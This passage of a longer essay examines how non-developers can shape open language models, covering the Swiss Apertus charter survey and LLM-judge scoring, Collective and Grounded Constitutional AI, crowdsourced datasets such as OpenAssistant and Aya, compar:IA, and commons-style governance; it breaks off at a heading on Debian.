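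Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) argue in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* that ready-made preference data and reward models generally do not account for the values of any particular population. They therefore wrote their own charter for questions with a moral, political, social or cultural side. They started from values they associate with the Swiss constitution, including neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and respect for cultural diversity.

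The charter has 11 articles, each with three to nine clauses, and fills a little over two pages. Much of it could come from any AI company's policy, such as the rules that the model should be honest, separate facts from opinions, and refuse to help with violence. Other parts are recognisably Swiss. Under Article 7, the model should favour consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions over central ones, and careful steps over abrupt change. These are political positions that might seem like common sense to a civil servant in Bern but not to someone trying to bring down a dictator.

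A country's constitution is a better guide to its shared values than the opinions of a few engineers. But no constitution covers how a chatbot should answer a question about abortion, so the team still had to choose which values to use and work out what they meant in a conversation.

### What the survey asked

The team reports recruiting 163 Swiss residents through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and through a research laboratory at ETH Zurich. Each person read all 11 articles in random order and answered the same question about each: "When interacting with human users, to what extent should AI chatbots follow this principle?" The five answers ran from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not", with "neutral/unsure" in the middle.

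To calculate agreement, Hernández-Cano and colleagues left out the neutral answers:

agreement = yes answers / (yes answers + no answers)

Agreement ranged from 92.6% for Article 6, on the limits of professional advice, to 99.4% for Articles 1 and 2, on the quality of responses and reasoning. The table shows six of the articles, and its third column gives both kinds of yes combined as a percentage of all answers, including neutral ones.

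| Article | Definitely yes | Any yes, neutral answers counted | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning | 87.1% | 96.8% | 99.4% |
| 4. Preventing harm | 91.3% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| 10. Human agency | 70.2% | 91.3% | 96.7% |
| 7. Collective decision-making | 61.0% | 87.5% | 94.9% |
| 9. Long-term orientation | 59.5% | 86.0% | 93.6% |
| 6. Professional boundaries | 61.8% | 88.1% | 92.6% |

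Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give a mean agreement of 97.3%, but their figures for the 11 articles average 96.4%. The number of respondents is also uncertain. They say the statistics cover only the respondents who passed an attention check, about 88%, which would leave about 143 of the 163. One person in 143 is 0.7%, yet several results are 0.5%, which would fit one person in a group of about 185. Since 163 is 88% of 185, it may be the number who passed, not the number recruited. None of this changes the main result that large majorities approved of every article.

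It is harder to say what respondents approved of. Article 3 has nine clauses, covering courtesy, plain-language summaries, different cultures and when to avoid taking sides. Someone who liked eight of them and objected to the ninth could give only one answer for the whole article. Respondents also couldn't propose articles, and they never saw how the model would answer anyone.

Respondents also didn't have to choose between articles in a real case. Suppose the health worker's app runs on a version of Apertus, which is plausible because researchers in Lausanne have used Apertus as one of the starting points for open medical models. She asks what to tell the mother whose child has had a double dose. Article 1 calls for clear, actionable steps. Under Article 6, the model should give background information instead of advice on a specific case, and refer people to a qualified professional. But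 the health worker may be the most qualified person the mother can reach. A respondent could sincerely approve of both articles without having a view on which should take priority here.

A second task did ask people to set priorities, by dragging the 11 articles into order from most to least important for chatbots. Article 2, on verified facts and sound reasoning, ranked well above the rest, which fits what PRISM participants said about truthfulness. Harm prevention and human agency also ranked high. Collective decision-making, long-term orientation and resolving value conflicts ranked relatively low.

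The most recognisably Swiss article was therefore one of the less important ones to people living in Switzerland, though most respondents still said chatbots should follow it. Because respondents ranked the articles in the abstract, the ranking can't show whether someone who puts safety above autonomy would still do so when an elderly patient wants to stop taking a medicine. The instructions that the team later used to score the model's answers give every article the same weight, regardless of rank.

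### How a charter becomes a score

To turn the charter into training, the Apertus team began by sorting the questions in Ai2's preference data for OLMo 2 into two groups. Controversial questions were those whose answers depend on a person's ideology, and the rest were mostly technical, factual or mathematical.

Alibaba's Qwen3-32B sorted the questions. On a test of 800 labels, its labels matched those of volunteers at the two universities 73% of the time. The task was also hard for the volunteers, who were unanimous on only 52% of items. After adding questions from other sources, including PRISM, the team had 72,698 controversial questions and 380,537 others.

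In training, the team used charter scores only for the controversial questions, about 16% of the total. For the other 84%, it used a reward model that another group had built on Llama 3.1 and trained on 26 million pairs of answers. That is reasonable for algebra, but the health worker's question about a dose could easily count as factual. The reward model, rather than the charter, would then determine whether warmth or frankness scored better.

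For each controversial question, five open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba wrote answers, often while playing one of 200,000 invented characters. An early version of Apertus wrote ten drafts of its own. Qwen3-32B then read the whole charter, the question and one answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 9. The team didn't simply take the number that Qwen wrote. It used the probability that Qwen gave to each possible number:

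score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 9 × p(9)

If Qwen gave a 20% probability to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the answer would score 7.1. Qwen also compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs to rank them.

The next step turned the scores into rewards. An answer's reward was the share of Apertus's ten drafts that scored no higher than it did. An answer that matched or beat nine of the drafts earned 0.9, whether those drafts were excellent or terrible. Training then made answers with high rewards more likely, using much the same mathematics that turned 71% of the ratings into nearly all of the answers in the earlier example. At the team's reported average penalty strength of about 0.03, an answer with a reward of 0.9 would in theory become about 600,000 times more likely relative to one with 0.5. Real training stops far short of that, but a small difference in Qwen's ratings can still have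 a large effect.

The scores therefore depend heavily on how Qwen interprets the charter. Clause 3.8, for instance, requires the AI to distinguish between defending fundamental rights and taking a partisan position, and people disagree bitterly about where that line falls. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who also have to apply general language to cases that nobody foresaw. Judges give reasons for their rulings, which guide later decisions and let others criticise the ruling. The Apertus team told Qwen to reply with only a number, without thinking or explaining. This saves a lot of computing over so many answers, but outsiders can see only the scores and have no reasoning to examine.

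The team did test the judge by having Qwen make a good answer worse in stages, adding false facts, bad logic, typos and so on, and then checking whether the scores fell. This shows that Qwen can recognise a bad answer, but not that it would agree with Swiss residents on which of two well-written answers about immigration better respects the charter. The survey could have tested this at little extra cost by asking people to compare some pairs of answers.

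Bladon and Bent found that Qwen 2.5 favoured China in disputes between countries, which is a reason to want such a test. Their finding isn't evidence that the newer Qwen3-32B misread the charter, and a judge from any other country could have its own leanings. Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, describes using several open-weight models as judges in his 2026 slides, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, which should make the scores less dependent on any one company. He also writes that the team trains the model's behaviour "without direct human feedback".

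Apertus was also trained on example answers based on the charter, but these made up only 226 of the roughly 4.2 million examples in the set. The same set had 298,556 examples from WildChat, about 1,300 for each one based on the charter. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, training on WildChat made a small Llama model more neutral on immigration, but nobody has shown that it had the same effect on Apertus.

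Finally, the team put a summary of the charter in the standing instructions it recommends for chatbots, but anyone who deploys a chatbot can delete those instructions in seconds.

### Has the public revised it?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote that the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, planned to let other institutions, communities and stakeholders help revise and develop the charter's principles through a "democratized process". The charter's preamble also includes a promise of "participatory refinement".

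Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026. According to its model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, it continued the first version's training and used a new post-training recipe, so the team could have trained it on a revised charter. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* reports that the new version more closely follows the Swiss AI Charter, now called the Apertus Charter. The universities' announcement credits feedback from the first release but doesn't mention the charter or any public revision of it.

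Following a text more closely is different from letting people rewrite it, and it is still unclear whether the promised revision has taken place. The team may be saving it for Apertus 2.0, which *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports is due in 2027. Schlag's slides describe the charter as "our current view" of how models should behave, which leaves room for changes but suggests the view is still the team's.

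A wider revision would have to decide who counts as the public. Apertus's training data covers more than 1,800 languages, and Ibrahim reports over four million downloads and more than 100 adapted versions. AI Singapore built one of these versions for Southeast Asian languages. The people who use it have inherited at least some of a charter that the Swiss team tested only on people in Switzerland, and they may feel differently about neutrality or slow change. AI Singapore can train the model further on its own principles, but users have to rely on AI Singapore to do so.

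### When people supply the principles

In 2023 the American company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried a more open method, called Collective Constitutional AI, with about 1,000 Americans. According to *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), participants proposed principles themselves and then voted on a subset of the proposals. This let them raise anything they thought the company had forgotten, which the Swiss respondents could not do.

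About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. This suggests that developers' values are not wildly different from other people's, but the public also contributed many ideas that the company had not written down. Anthropic then trained one model on each list. The model that followed the public's list showed less bias than the other on a test of social stereotypes and did about as well in language and mathematics. Public input had a measured effect on the model's behaviour, though the evidence comes from a single experiment in which the company took part. Anthropic did not release the model openly, so outsiders could not run it or build on it.

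Most people who use a chatbot never propose principles for it, but they do choose between answers, so researchers have tried to infer principles from those choices. Inverse Constitutional AI uses a language model to generate principles that might explain which answers people preferred, then keeps the ones that best predict those preferences.

Bell and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. A user typed "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asked the user to rephrase it in English, and a longer one politely asked what "flurk" and "glooben" meant. The rater preferred the longer reply. A program that saw only this choice might conclude that the rater liked detail, but the rater's written explanation said the short reply seemed snarky and dismissive. The health worker's tap on the longer draft also doesn't show the reason for the choice.

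Their alternative, Grounded Constitutional AI, starts from explanations like this one. A language model turns them into possible principles, and a program groups similar ones. The language model then summarises each group, and the method keeps the summaries that best predict people's choices. Bell and colleagues also used PRISM participants' written descriptions of how they wanted a model to behave. They took five principles from each source to make a list of ten, and made another list of ten from preferences alone for comparison.

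Fifty-one people saw both lists. For their own use, 41 preferred the list based on explanations and descriptions, and 10 preferred the other. The result was almost identical when they chose principles to govern AI for the whole US population. People who gave safety, ethics or fairness as a reason always chose the list based on explanations and descriptions. Most who chose the other list wanted direct answers or found it clearer.

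The experiment doesn't show that explanations alone made the difference, because half of the winning list came from the PRISM descriptions, which mention fairness, safety and tone far more often than the explanations do. People comparing two polite answers have little reason to write that a model should never help a murderer. A fairer test of explanations would leave out the PRISM descriptions.

When another 50 people rated principles from the two lists one at a time, the clear preference for one list disappeared. On a five-point scale, personal agreement averaged 4.57 for the preference-based list and 4.44 for the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The preference-based principles even scored higher for fairness.

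This makes the Swiss result look less impressive. The Apertus team also asked about principles one at a time, and people seem to approve of most sensible principles presented that way. They may react differently to a whole list, especially when they can compare it with another and notice what is missing. Agreement above 90% therefore shows that few respondents objected to the articles, but respondents might still have preferred a different charter. Bell and colleagues' samples were small, and their participants probably had different expectations from Swiss residents, so the comparison is only suggestive. Researchers could easily test it by showing Swiss residents two complete charters.

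The choice of list also affected how a model behaved. Bell and colleagues trained one version of Mistral's open-weight 7B model on each list and gave both versions 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of answers from the version trained on explanations and descriptions, and 37% from the version trained on preferences alone. The two versions scored about the same on tests of general knowledge and social bias.

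Even so, Bell and colleagues describe the principles on their lists as candidates. Their program measures how well a principle predicts choices or how closely people's statements resemble each other, and they warn against treating either measure as a sign that people support a principle. The people whose words went into the lists never saw the final principles, so Bell and colleagues recommend that developers ask them to check the result before training a model on it.

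### Was it token participation?

A consultation is token if the organisers ask for views that have no real chance of affecting what they do. Critics have made the charge of tokenism most fully against OpenAI, which in 2023 paid ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to help govern AI.

For *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly read the teams' reports and heard from members of six teams. In most of the teams' experiments, participants submitted statements, voted on other people's, and ended up with principles that most of them could accept. Moats and Ganguly attribute this similarity largely to OpenAI, which asked for at least 500 participants in each experiment and gave a similar procedure as an example.

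Critics object that when the public is asked for principles, the most important questions have already been settled. People can say how a general chatbot should behave, but they have little chance to question the company's business model or data, or to say they don't want a chatbot at all. Many of the teams felt that OpenAI wasn't very interested in the results, and some suspected it already had a plan. Marci Harris, of the civic technology group POPVOX, has said that an exercise with nothing at stake is just "market research".

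OpenAI has a partial defence. It said the experiments were non-binding pilots, and its call for proposals cited research on "participation washing", the use of narrow consultation to hold off regulation. By all accounts, it didn't try to steer the teams after funding them. The programme's purpose was to find methods, so it seems unfair to call it token just because no model changed. A better test is whether OpenAI later used the methods. Moats and Ganguly found that it had involved members of at least two teams in later work but had not clearly explained what it would do with the public's input.

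OpenAI asked for public input again in 2025, this time on the document that specifies how its models should behave. Meta has held community forums about AI. Both companies release open-weight models, but it is unclear whether either exercise changed any of those models.

The charge is weaker against Anthropic's experiment, because a fairly large group of people proposed the principles, and the company trained a model on them and measured the difference. But only Anthropic could decide whether any model that people used would follow them.

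Apertus is almost the opposite case. Its charter did shape a model that anyone can download, but the survey respondents wrote none of it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they ran the survey partly to make sure the values were suitable for training, and widespread objections to Article 7 might well have led them to change it. But such objections were unlikely, because the wording was so agreeable and the survey offered no alternative. The team concluded that the charter "captures shared Swiss values", but the survey was good evidence for a more modest claim, that few of the people asked objected to the articles. Website owners arguably had more direct influence on Apertus than the respondents did, since the team excluded pages from the training data if their owners had blocked AI crawlers.

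More participants would not solve this problem, because 10,000 people answering the same question would probably have approved of the articles too. Some of OpenAI's teams asked different questions. One team, Case Law for AI, gave people a specific situation, such as a guest refusing to leave somebody's apartment, and asked them to choose between a model's possible responses. The team then varied details like how long the guest had stayed or which state the apartment was in, to see when people's answers changed.

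A similar exercise could use the double-dose case. Participants might want the model to be blunt if the child is already drowsy, and gentler if the mistake was small and the mother is terrified. Their choices would help show how far Article 1 should give way to Article 6. Somebody would still have to write the cases and settle disagreements, but a developer could learn things from the answers that it can't learn from a vote for "preventing harm".

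Another approach is to ask about problems before asking about principles. Moats and Ganguly tried this with a few teachers in Kolkata, found through personal contacts, who asked ChatGPT to write quizzes. Moats and Ganguly expected the teachers to object to Western examples, but the teachers didn't mind a grammar question about a quick brown fox. One teacher worried instead that if teachers across the country used the same chatbot, students would learn to predict the questions.

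## Can non-developers shape a model through ratings, data and tests?

The Kolkata teachers noticed a problem that a developer might have missed, but they could only describe it. People who do not program can also supply material that developers use directly. They can write and rate answers for a model to learn from, give or withhold text and recordings, and write test questions that expose a model's mistakes.

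### Volunteers who wrote a chatbot's answers

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to build an open chatbot from volunteers' work. Over 13,500 people wrote and judged conversations through a website, without writing any code. One volunteer wrote an opening request, others answered as the chatbot, and others replied as the user. Each message could have several replies, so conversations branched. Volunteers also flagged spam, rated messages for qualities such as helpfulness, and ranked the competing chatbot answers.

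Several people ranked each set of answers, and the project merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. For every pair of answers, the method counts how many people preferred each one. It accepts the most lopsided results first and skips any result that would create a circle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A.

Suppose three volunteers rank three replies to the health worker: a warm one, a frank one and a refusal. All three put the refusal last, but two prefer the warm reply to the frank one and the third prefers the frank one. The merged order is warm, frank, refusal, the same as if all three had preferred the warm reply. A developer who trains on the merged order can't see that one volunteer disagreed. That information is lost even before training, which itself favours the majority.

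The volunteers were supposed to rank answers by how well they followed the project's guidelines, not by their own beliefs. The guidelines put accuracy and helpfulness first. Answers also had to be polite and concise, warn people about risks in subjects like medicine, and give at least two common viewpoints when a user asked for an opinion. One rule, which penalised answers that buried the requested information in unnecessary detail, would have suited the health worker.

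Common rules made sense because thousands of people ranking by personal taste would have trained the model on contradictory rankings. But Kilcher and colleagues observed that the trained models followed the guidelines closely, so whoever wrote the guidelines probably had more influence than a typical volunteer. Volunteers could rate each guideline in an online survey or suggest changes on GitHub, but they had no vote on the result.

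### Who answers an open invitation

Two later projects recruited contributors differently. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cohere's research group invited fluent speakers of many languages to write requests and answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, for which Meta paid people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers.

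| Project | How people joined | Contributors | What they produced | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Open invitation, unpaid | Over 13,500 | 161,443 messages in 35 languages | Of 270 who answered a survey, 89.1% were male; median age 26 |
| Aya | Open invitation to speakers of many languages, unpaid | 2,997 registered users in 119 countries | 204,114 examples in 65 languages | 68.1% male; over two-thirds aged 18 to 35 |
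| Community Alignment | Hired through a data-labelling platform, $28 to $90 an hour | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them not in English | 2,215 of them form groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity |

OpenAssistant did attract newcomers. Of the 270 people surveyed, 111 had never contributed to a community project before, and education levels varied widely. But Kilcher and colleagues advertised the survey on the project's Discord channel, so it mostly reached the keenest volunteers, and only about 2% of all volunteers responded. The true share of men could be higher or lower.

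An open invitation tends to produce a lopsided crowd because some people are more likely to hear about it, have time for it and feel that it is meant for them. The effect is simple to calculate:

group's share of volunteers = (its share of the population × its joining rate) / (the same product, added up over all groups)

If half the population is male and men are eight times as likely as women to join, about 89% of the volunteers will be men. Inviting ten times as many people would bring in ten times as many volunteers, but the share of men would stay the same.

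Publicity and practical details can both affect who contributes. English and Spanish dominated OpenAssistant's data, and Kilcher and colleagues attribute the amount of Spanish to prominent Spanish-speaking machine learning figures who promoted the project. Aya at first required a Discord account, then also accepted Google accounts after the team learned that people in some countries couldn't use Discord or rarely did. Its site also worked on phones, which 46% of users chose over a desktop computer. Aya still had about 2.4 men for every woman.

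Even in a balanced crowd, a few people can have most of the influence. A small number of OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote a large part of its data. In Aya, five people or fewer wrote all the examples in 12 of the languages, and a single person wrote all the examples in Zulu, as did another in Sindhi. The Zulu volunteer had unusual influence for someone outside the development team, but nobody chose that person to represent millions of other Zulu speakers, who may disagree about religion or how bluntly to give bad news.

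Aya's organisers also influenced what people wrote. Halfway through the project, they introduced a quality score and encouraged contributors to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Answers then became noticeably longer. Longer answers may help a model write fluently in a language with little training data, but the health worker, who has to search through pleasantries to find doses, might have preferred the short ones.

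The developers then decided which contributions to use. So many volunteers wrote in Wolof, a West African language, that the project added it to the dataset, although it wasn't on the original list of 101 languages. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the developers had to exclude it from training. The original list came from the languages that an older model, mT5, could handle, which may be why. The Wolof speakers had done what the project asked, but their work had no effect on that model.

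### A better sample with the same four answers

Some groups are more likely to join surveys than others, so polling companies set a target for each group and recruit until they meet it. Zhang and colleagues used this approach in a separate survey of 15,000 people before they built Community Alignment. The polling company YouGov matched its samples in the five countries to the population by age, gender, education and region, and by race in the United States. This ensures that older women, for instance, get their share of the answers, but those who agree to take surveys may still differ from those who don't. Even the varied group that Kirk and colleagues recruited for PRISM had too many white, Western and educated people.

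Each person in Meta's survey saw 20 everyday requests, each with four possible answers. One answer came from Llama 3.3, and the researchers had prepared the other three to express different values. Some requests offered a choice between traditional or religious values and secular ones, and others between security and self-expression. In every country, people's preferences varied widely. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested varied much less, and nearly all their English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The researchers estimated that the models' range covered only 41% of people's preferences.

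Developers usually have models write the answers that people rate. Raters can only choose among those answers, so better recruitment of raters can't make up for viewpoints the answers leave out. When Zhang and colleagues had models write sets of four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer. A devout rater who asks for help with grief and gets four secular replies can pick the kindest one, but her choice won't teach the model that she wanted to hear about her faith.

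They addressed this simply by asking one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with an answer that emphasised security rose from 30% to 53%. They then tried to use both kinds of set to train Llama models towards particular values. Models fine-tuned on the varied sets expressed the intended value better than the originals about 70% to 90% of the time, while those fine-tuned on ordinary sets did so only about as often as chance would predict.

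GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers in that experiment and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would like the trained models. It is still good evidence that a model can't learn a preference from answers that don't differ.

Meta used the new method to build Community Alignment. Its ratings came from the hired annotators in the table, not YouGov's national samples, so the dataset is less representative than the survey that inspired it. But it does show where people disagreed, because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. A developer can see, for example, that three people out of ten wanted frankness, read any reasons they gave, and decide whether to act on that preference.

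### A shared store of feedback

One-off projects like these go out of date. A company that runs its own chatbot can collect new ratings from its users every day, but developers of open models often can't, because other organisations run the apps. For instance, Current AI built a chatbot on Apertus, and Petersen's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* explains that the Swiss university EPFL does not operate it or manage its user data. This is good for privacy, but if the health worker taps a thumbs-down button in the charity's app, the consortium will probably never know.

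As Linåker and colleagues note, people who work on open source AI have called for a shared system that would make users' feedback available to everyone. France has built part of one, a public website run by the Ministry of Culture and the government's digital department, which Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues describe in *compar:IA* (2026). Without needing an account, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one before the site reveals their names. Between October 2024 and February 2026, the site collected over 600,000 prompts, about 89% of them in French, and 250,000 votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) describes a combined release in July 2026 with about 208,000 reactions to at least 119 models.

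Joining the site is easy partly because it doesn't ask people who they are. The ministry therefore can't tell whether women or pensioners voted differently, or give more weight to groups that rarely visit. Termignon and colleagues expect visitors to be more interested in technology than the average person. The site is also popular in schools, and its organisers expected a national digital-skills course to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. Only about 3% of the topics concern health. People hesitate to enter sensitive questions because the ministry may publish them, and the health worker would have good reason not to describe a patient's overdose there.

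The ministry and the digital department run the site and aim to share its governance more widely later. They publish the data under an open licence, but answers from closed models and some open-weight ones can be used only for analysis and testing, not training. A developer may therefore be able to see that a visitor preferred an answer without being allowed to train on it. The organisers also have trouble finding out what people do with the data. Eight of the 25 users who replied to a survey mainly used it to train models.

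Another approach is to let people decide what happens to each conversation. *Public AI Data Flywheel* describes a public chat service where users can keep a chat temporary, let the service compute only anonymous totals (the default), or let approved researchers study their chats. *Data Flywheels and Public AI* proposes that users could also volunteer "notable chats", good, bad or merely interesting. The health worker could use something like this to submit the one conversation in which the app hid a dose, after removing the mother's details. But most people never change a default, so the public part of the collection would probably come from a small group of enthusiasts.

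### Refusing to supply data

People can also try to influence a model by keeping their data out of it. BigCode, an open project that trained models to write code, let programmers check whether its dataset included their work and ask for its removal. Programmers could do this fairly easily because they knew which code they had published and under what name.

The Apertus team excluded sites that block AI crawlers, which is a more automatic process because owners only have to put instructions to the crawlers in a file on their site. Schlag puts the loss at 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the team applied refusals retroactively, so if a site had recently begun to refuse crawlers, its older pages could be removed too.

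The owner of a website makes these refusals, but may not have written what is on it. People who describe their illnesses on a forum can't block a crawler themselves. If the forum's owner blocks it, the block also excludes posts by people who would have been glad to help train a medical model.

Refusing to let a model train on one's work may do little to change how the model behaves. Suppose 1,000 web pages discuss a medical controversy, and 400 of them take the minority's side. If the owners of 80 of those 400 pages withdraw them because they object to AI, the minority's share falls from 40% to 35%. The owners have kept their work out of the model but have also made it slightly less likely to reflect their views. If both sides withdraw the same proportion of their pages, the balance doesn't change. Ceron and colleagues' datasets share a political lean, which suggests that a model may also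 pick up much the same leanings from whatever text remains.

Privacy and fair payment are good reasons for a right to withhold data, even if that right gives people no influence over the model. It can also give them bargaining power when their data is scarce. Without its one Zulu volunteer, Aya would have had no Zulu examples written by its contributors, whereas a developer who loses one English forum has thousands of others. Speakers of a language with few recordings could agree among themselves to supply more only on certain conditions.

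A licence can set out those conditions. In the Open Source Initiative's interview *Deshni Govender*, the South African representative of a German development programme mentions a pilot with Mozilla of community-centred licences for voice recordings. Govender worries that fully open data lets outsiders profit without giving anything back, while closed data limits innovation and communal effort. A community might, for example, ask for a free version of any speech model trained on its recordings, or a chance to test the model before release.

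Such conditions are hard to combine with open source AI. If they cover only the recordings, anyone can take the finished model and use it in ways the speakers dislike. If they also restrict the model, people lose the freedom to use it for any purpose, which the Open Source AI Definition requires. The community also has to find out who has used its recordings, and it has little evidence to go on when a developer publishes only the weights. Somebody has to negotiate for the speakers, who may disagree about whether a free model is a good enough reason to share their voices.

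### Letting communities write the tests

A test can also influence developers, because they want their models to score well. Lalani, Hadfield and colleagues (2025) worked with civil society organisations and community members in India to create Samiksha, a method for testing how models answer health questions. Their paper, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, describes how they used community feedback to help decide what to test, how to build the test and how to score the answers. Karya, an Indian organisation that took part, reports that Samiksha collected over 20,000 real questions across several subjects. Microsoft, another partner, reports 11 languages and 100,000 human evaluations.

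The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* argues for this approach. People who speak a language or know its history can tell when a chatbot makes a mistake, but laboratories in San Francisco shape its answers using mostly English data. The health worker could write a question about a double dose without knowing how training works. She could also say what a good answer must contain, such as the correct dose in the first line and the symptoms that mean the child should go to hospital.

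Contributing to a test also avoids some of the problems with ratings. A rater choosing between four bad answers can only pick the least bad, whereas a test with a clear standard can fail all four. People still have to agree on the standard, though. A doctor may insist that a good answer include a referral, while a health worker knows the referral is useless because the nearest clinic is a day's journey away.

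It is unclear whether any open developer has changed a model because of a community-written test, since developers can use test results without announcing it. Indian workers helped evaluate 29 models in ten languages for an earlier project, *PARIKSHA*, and the hope was that this would help developers improve their models over time. The clearest connection between these testers and a developer is Karya's partnership with Anthropic, a closed developer, to evaluate AI systems. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Jhilmil* likewise aims to improve "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models, many of which are closed.

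A community can sometimes act without the core developers. The charity could, without anyone's permission, run the same questions through several open models and choose the one that gives doses most clearly. The start-up could write better answers to the questions its model failed and fine-tune the model on them. For a health worker who can't switch apps, a test used by the deployer of her app may be more useful than a rating that the original developers might include in their next release.

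The test's usefulness depends heavily on how the organisers score and publish it. Samiksha uses automated scoring to handle large numbers of answers, so someone has to check that the scores match the community's judgement. If the organisers publish every question, developers can train models on them and raise their scores without improving anything else. If the organisers keep some questions secret, the question writers have to trust them to run the test fairly.

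## Can people who do not program be given a binding say?

People who write test questions, rate answers or reply to surveys depend on someone else to act on what they contribute. A binding say is a right to decide or veto that the developers cannot set aside at will. Suppose the health worker and her colleagues voted that every answer about a medicine must begin with the dose. The value of their vote would depend on who may take part, what they may decide, and what happens if the developers disagree. In all five forms of project that Linåker and colleagues identified, the final say belongs to developers, their employers or their sponsors.

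### How people govern things they share

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains the full value of an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that Hardin had described a pasture open to everyone. Many real pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems belong to a defined group that makes and enforces its own rules, and some of these groups have lasted for centuries. Ostrom identified eight principles that the long-lasting groups tended to follow.

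*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses her principles to classify shared control of AI. The table applies them to the model behind the health worker's app.

| Principle | What it means | What it could mean for an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know what they share and who belongs to the group | A list of members, and agreement on whether they govern the data, the weights or only the official version |
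| Fair and suitable rules | What people take matches what they give and fits local conditions | A company that profits from the model helps to pay for its upkeep, while a rural charity pays little or nothing |
| Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Health workers vote on the charter |
| Monitoring | Inspectors are members or answer to members | Users choose who tests each new version |
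| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and rise with the offence | A deployer that hides its changes gets a warning before it loses the right to use the model's name |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Members can get a quick hearing | The health worker can take a complaint to someone other than an engineer |
| The right to organise | Governments let the group run itself | The law recognises a cooperative or trust that controls the official version |
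| Nested groups | Small groups handle local matters and larger ones handle shared matters | Each charity decides on tone, and a joint council decides on the charter |

The comparison with pastures has a weakness, since a million people can copy the weights without using them up. Garrido-Merchán answers that the work of maintaining a model is scarce. Somebody has to clean the data, write the documentation and replace tests that have leaked into training sets, and a shared resource gets worse if everyone leaves that work to others. This is a good reason to share the upkeep, but it doesn't give users the motive to attend meetings that a herder has when his livelihood may depend on it, because the health worker's copy of the model will keep working whether or not she votes.

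Garrido-Merchán also rates how well existing AI institutions apply each principle. The ratings are his own judgement, and he calls them "a map, not a measurement". Graduated sanctions score lowest, because most groups can only punish people by excluding them. Even exclusion is difficult with an open model, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them.

### Who are the members?

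Garrido-Merchán regards collective choice as the principle that most clearly separates a commons from a company, whose owners set the rules, and from a regulator, whose rules are set by law. To give the people affected by its rules a say in them, a group has to know who those people are. A fishing village can count its boats, but people can download an open model without giving their names, and others may be affected by it without knowing it exists. By Ostrom's standards, an open-weight model is closer to Hardin's unrestricted pasture than to a commons.

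Any practical list of voters would leave somebody out:

- People who download the weights are mostly developers and deployers. The health worker has never downloaded them.
- People with accounts on apps would include her, if the charity cooperated, but not her patients. A company with ten million customers could also outvote every health worker in the country.
- Contributors have earned a say by the usual standards of open source, but most users contribute nothing.
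- Citizens of the country that paid for the model have a claim as taxpayers, but they may live a long way from the people who use it.

Nested groups could help. Health workers might elect a delegate within their charity, and the delegates of many charities might then vote on the model's charter. The consortium would not have to register every user, but a minority could win. Suppose five charities have five health workers each. A proposal could pass with the support of nine of the 25 health workers, three in each of three charities. With a third such layer, 27 people out of 125 would be enough, or less than 22%. The votes would have to be distributed in exactly this way, and requiring a larger majority would make a minority win harder. Still, each added layer puts another set of delegates between the health workers and the final vote.

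### BigScience

BigScience, the project that trained BLOOM in 2021 and 2022, had more than 1,000 contributors and gave them more influence than most AI projects do. Working groups discussed topics from data to law, and contributors wrote an ethical charter that committed the project to values such as inclusivity, openness and multilingualism.

People could take part in the project behind BLOOM without programming, since it also needed linguists, lawyers and social scientists. But most participants joined as researchers, and nobody had elected them to represent people who would use BLOOM through an app. The project had few such people to invite at the time. BLOOM came out in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, and the original version continued text instead of answering questions like a chatbot.

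The project released BLOOM under a Responsible AI Licence, which lets people use and adapt the model but prohibits certain uses. Anyone who shares the model must include the same prohibitions. One covers medical advice, so the charity would probably break the licence if it built the health worker's app on BLOOM. That rule is understandable for a model that often produced false information. A rural health worker might have asked for an exception for trained staff with no doctor nearby, but the people who wrote the licence did not have to consult her.

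Garrido-Merchán rates BLOOM highly for collective choice. This is fair if the community consists of the contributors, although Hugging Face's chief scientific officer could overrule them. It is much less fair if the community includes everyone the licence binds, because users had no vote on the rules that the contributors helped to make for them.

### Debian

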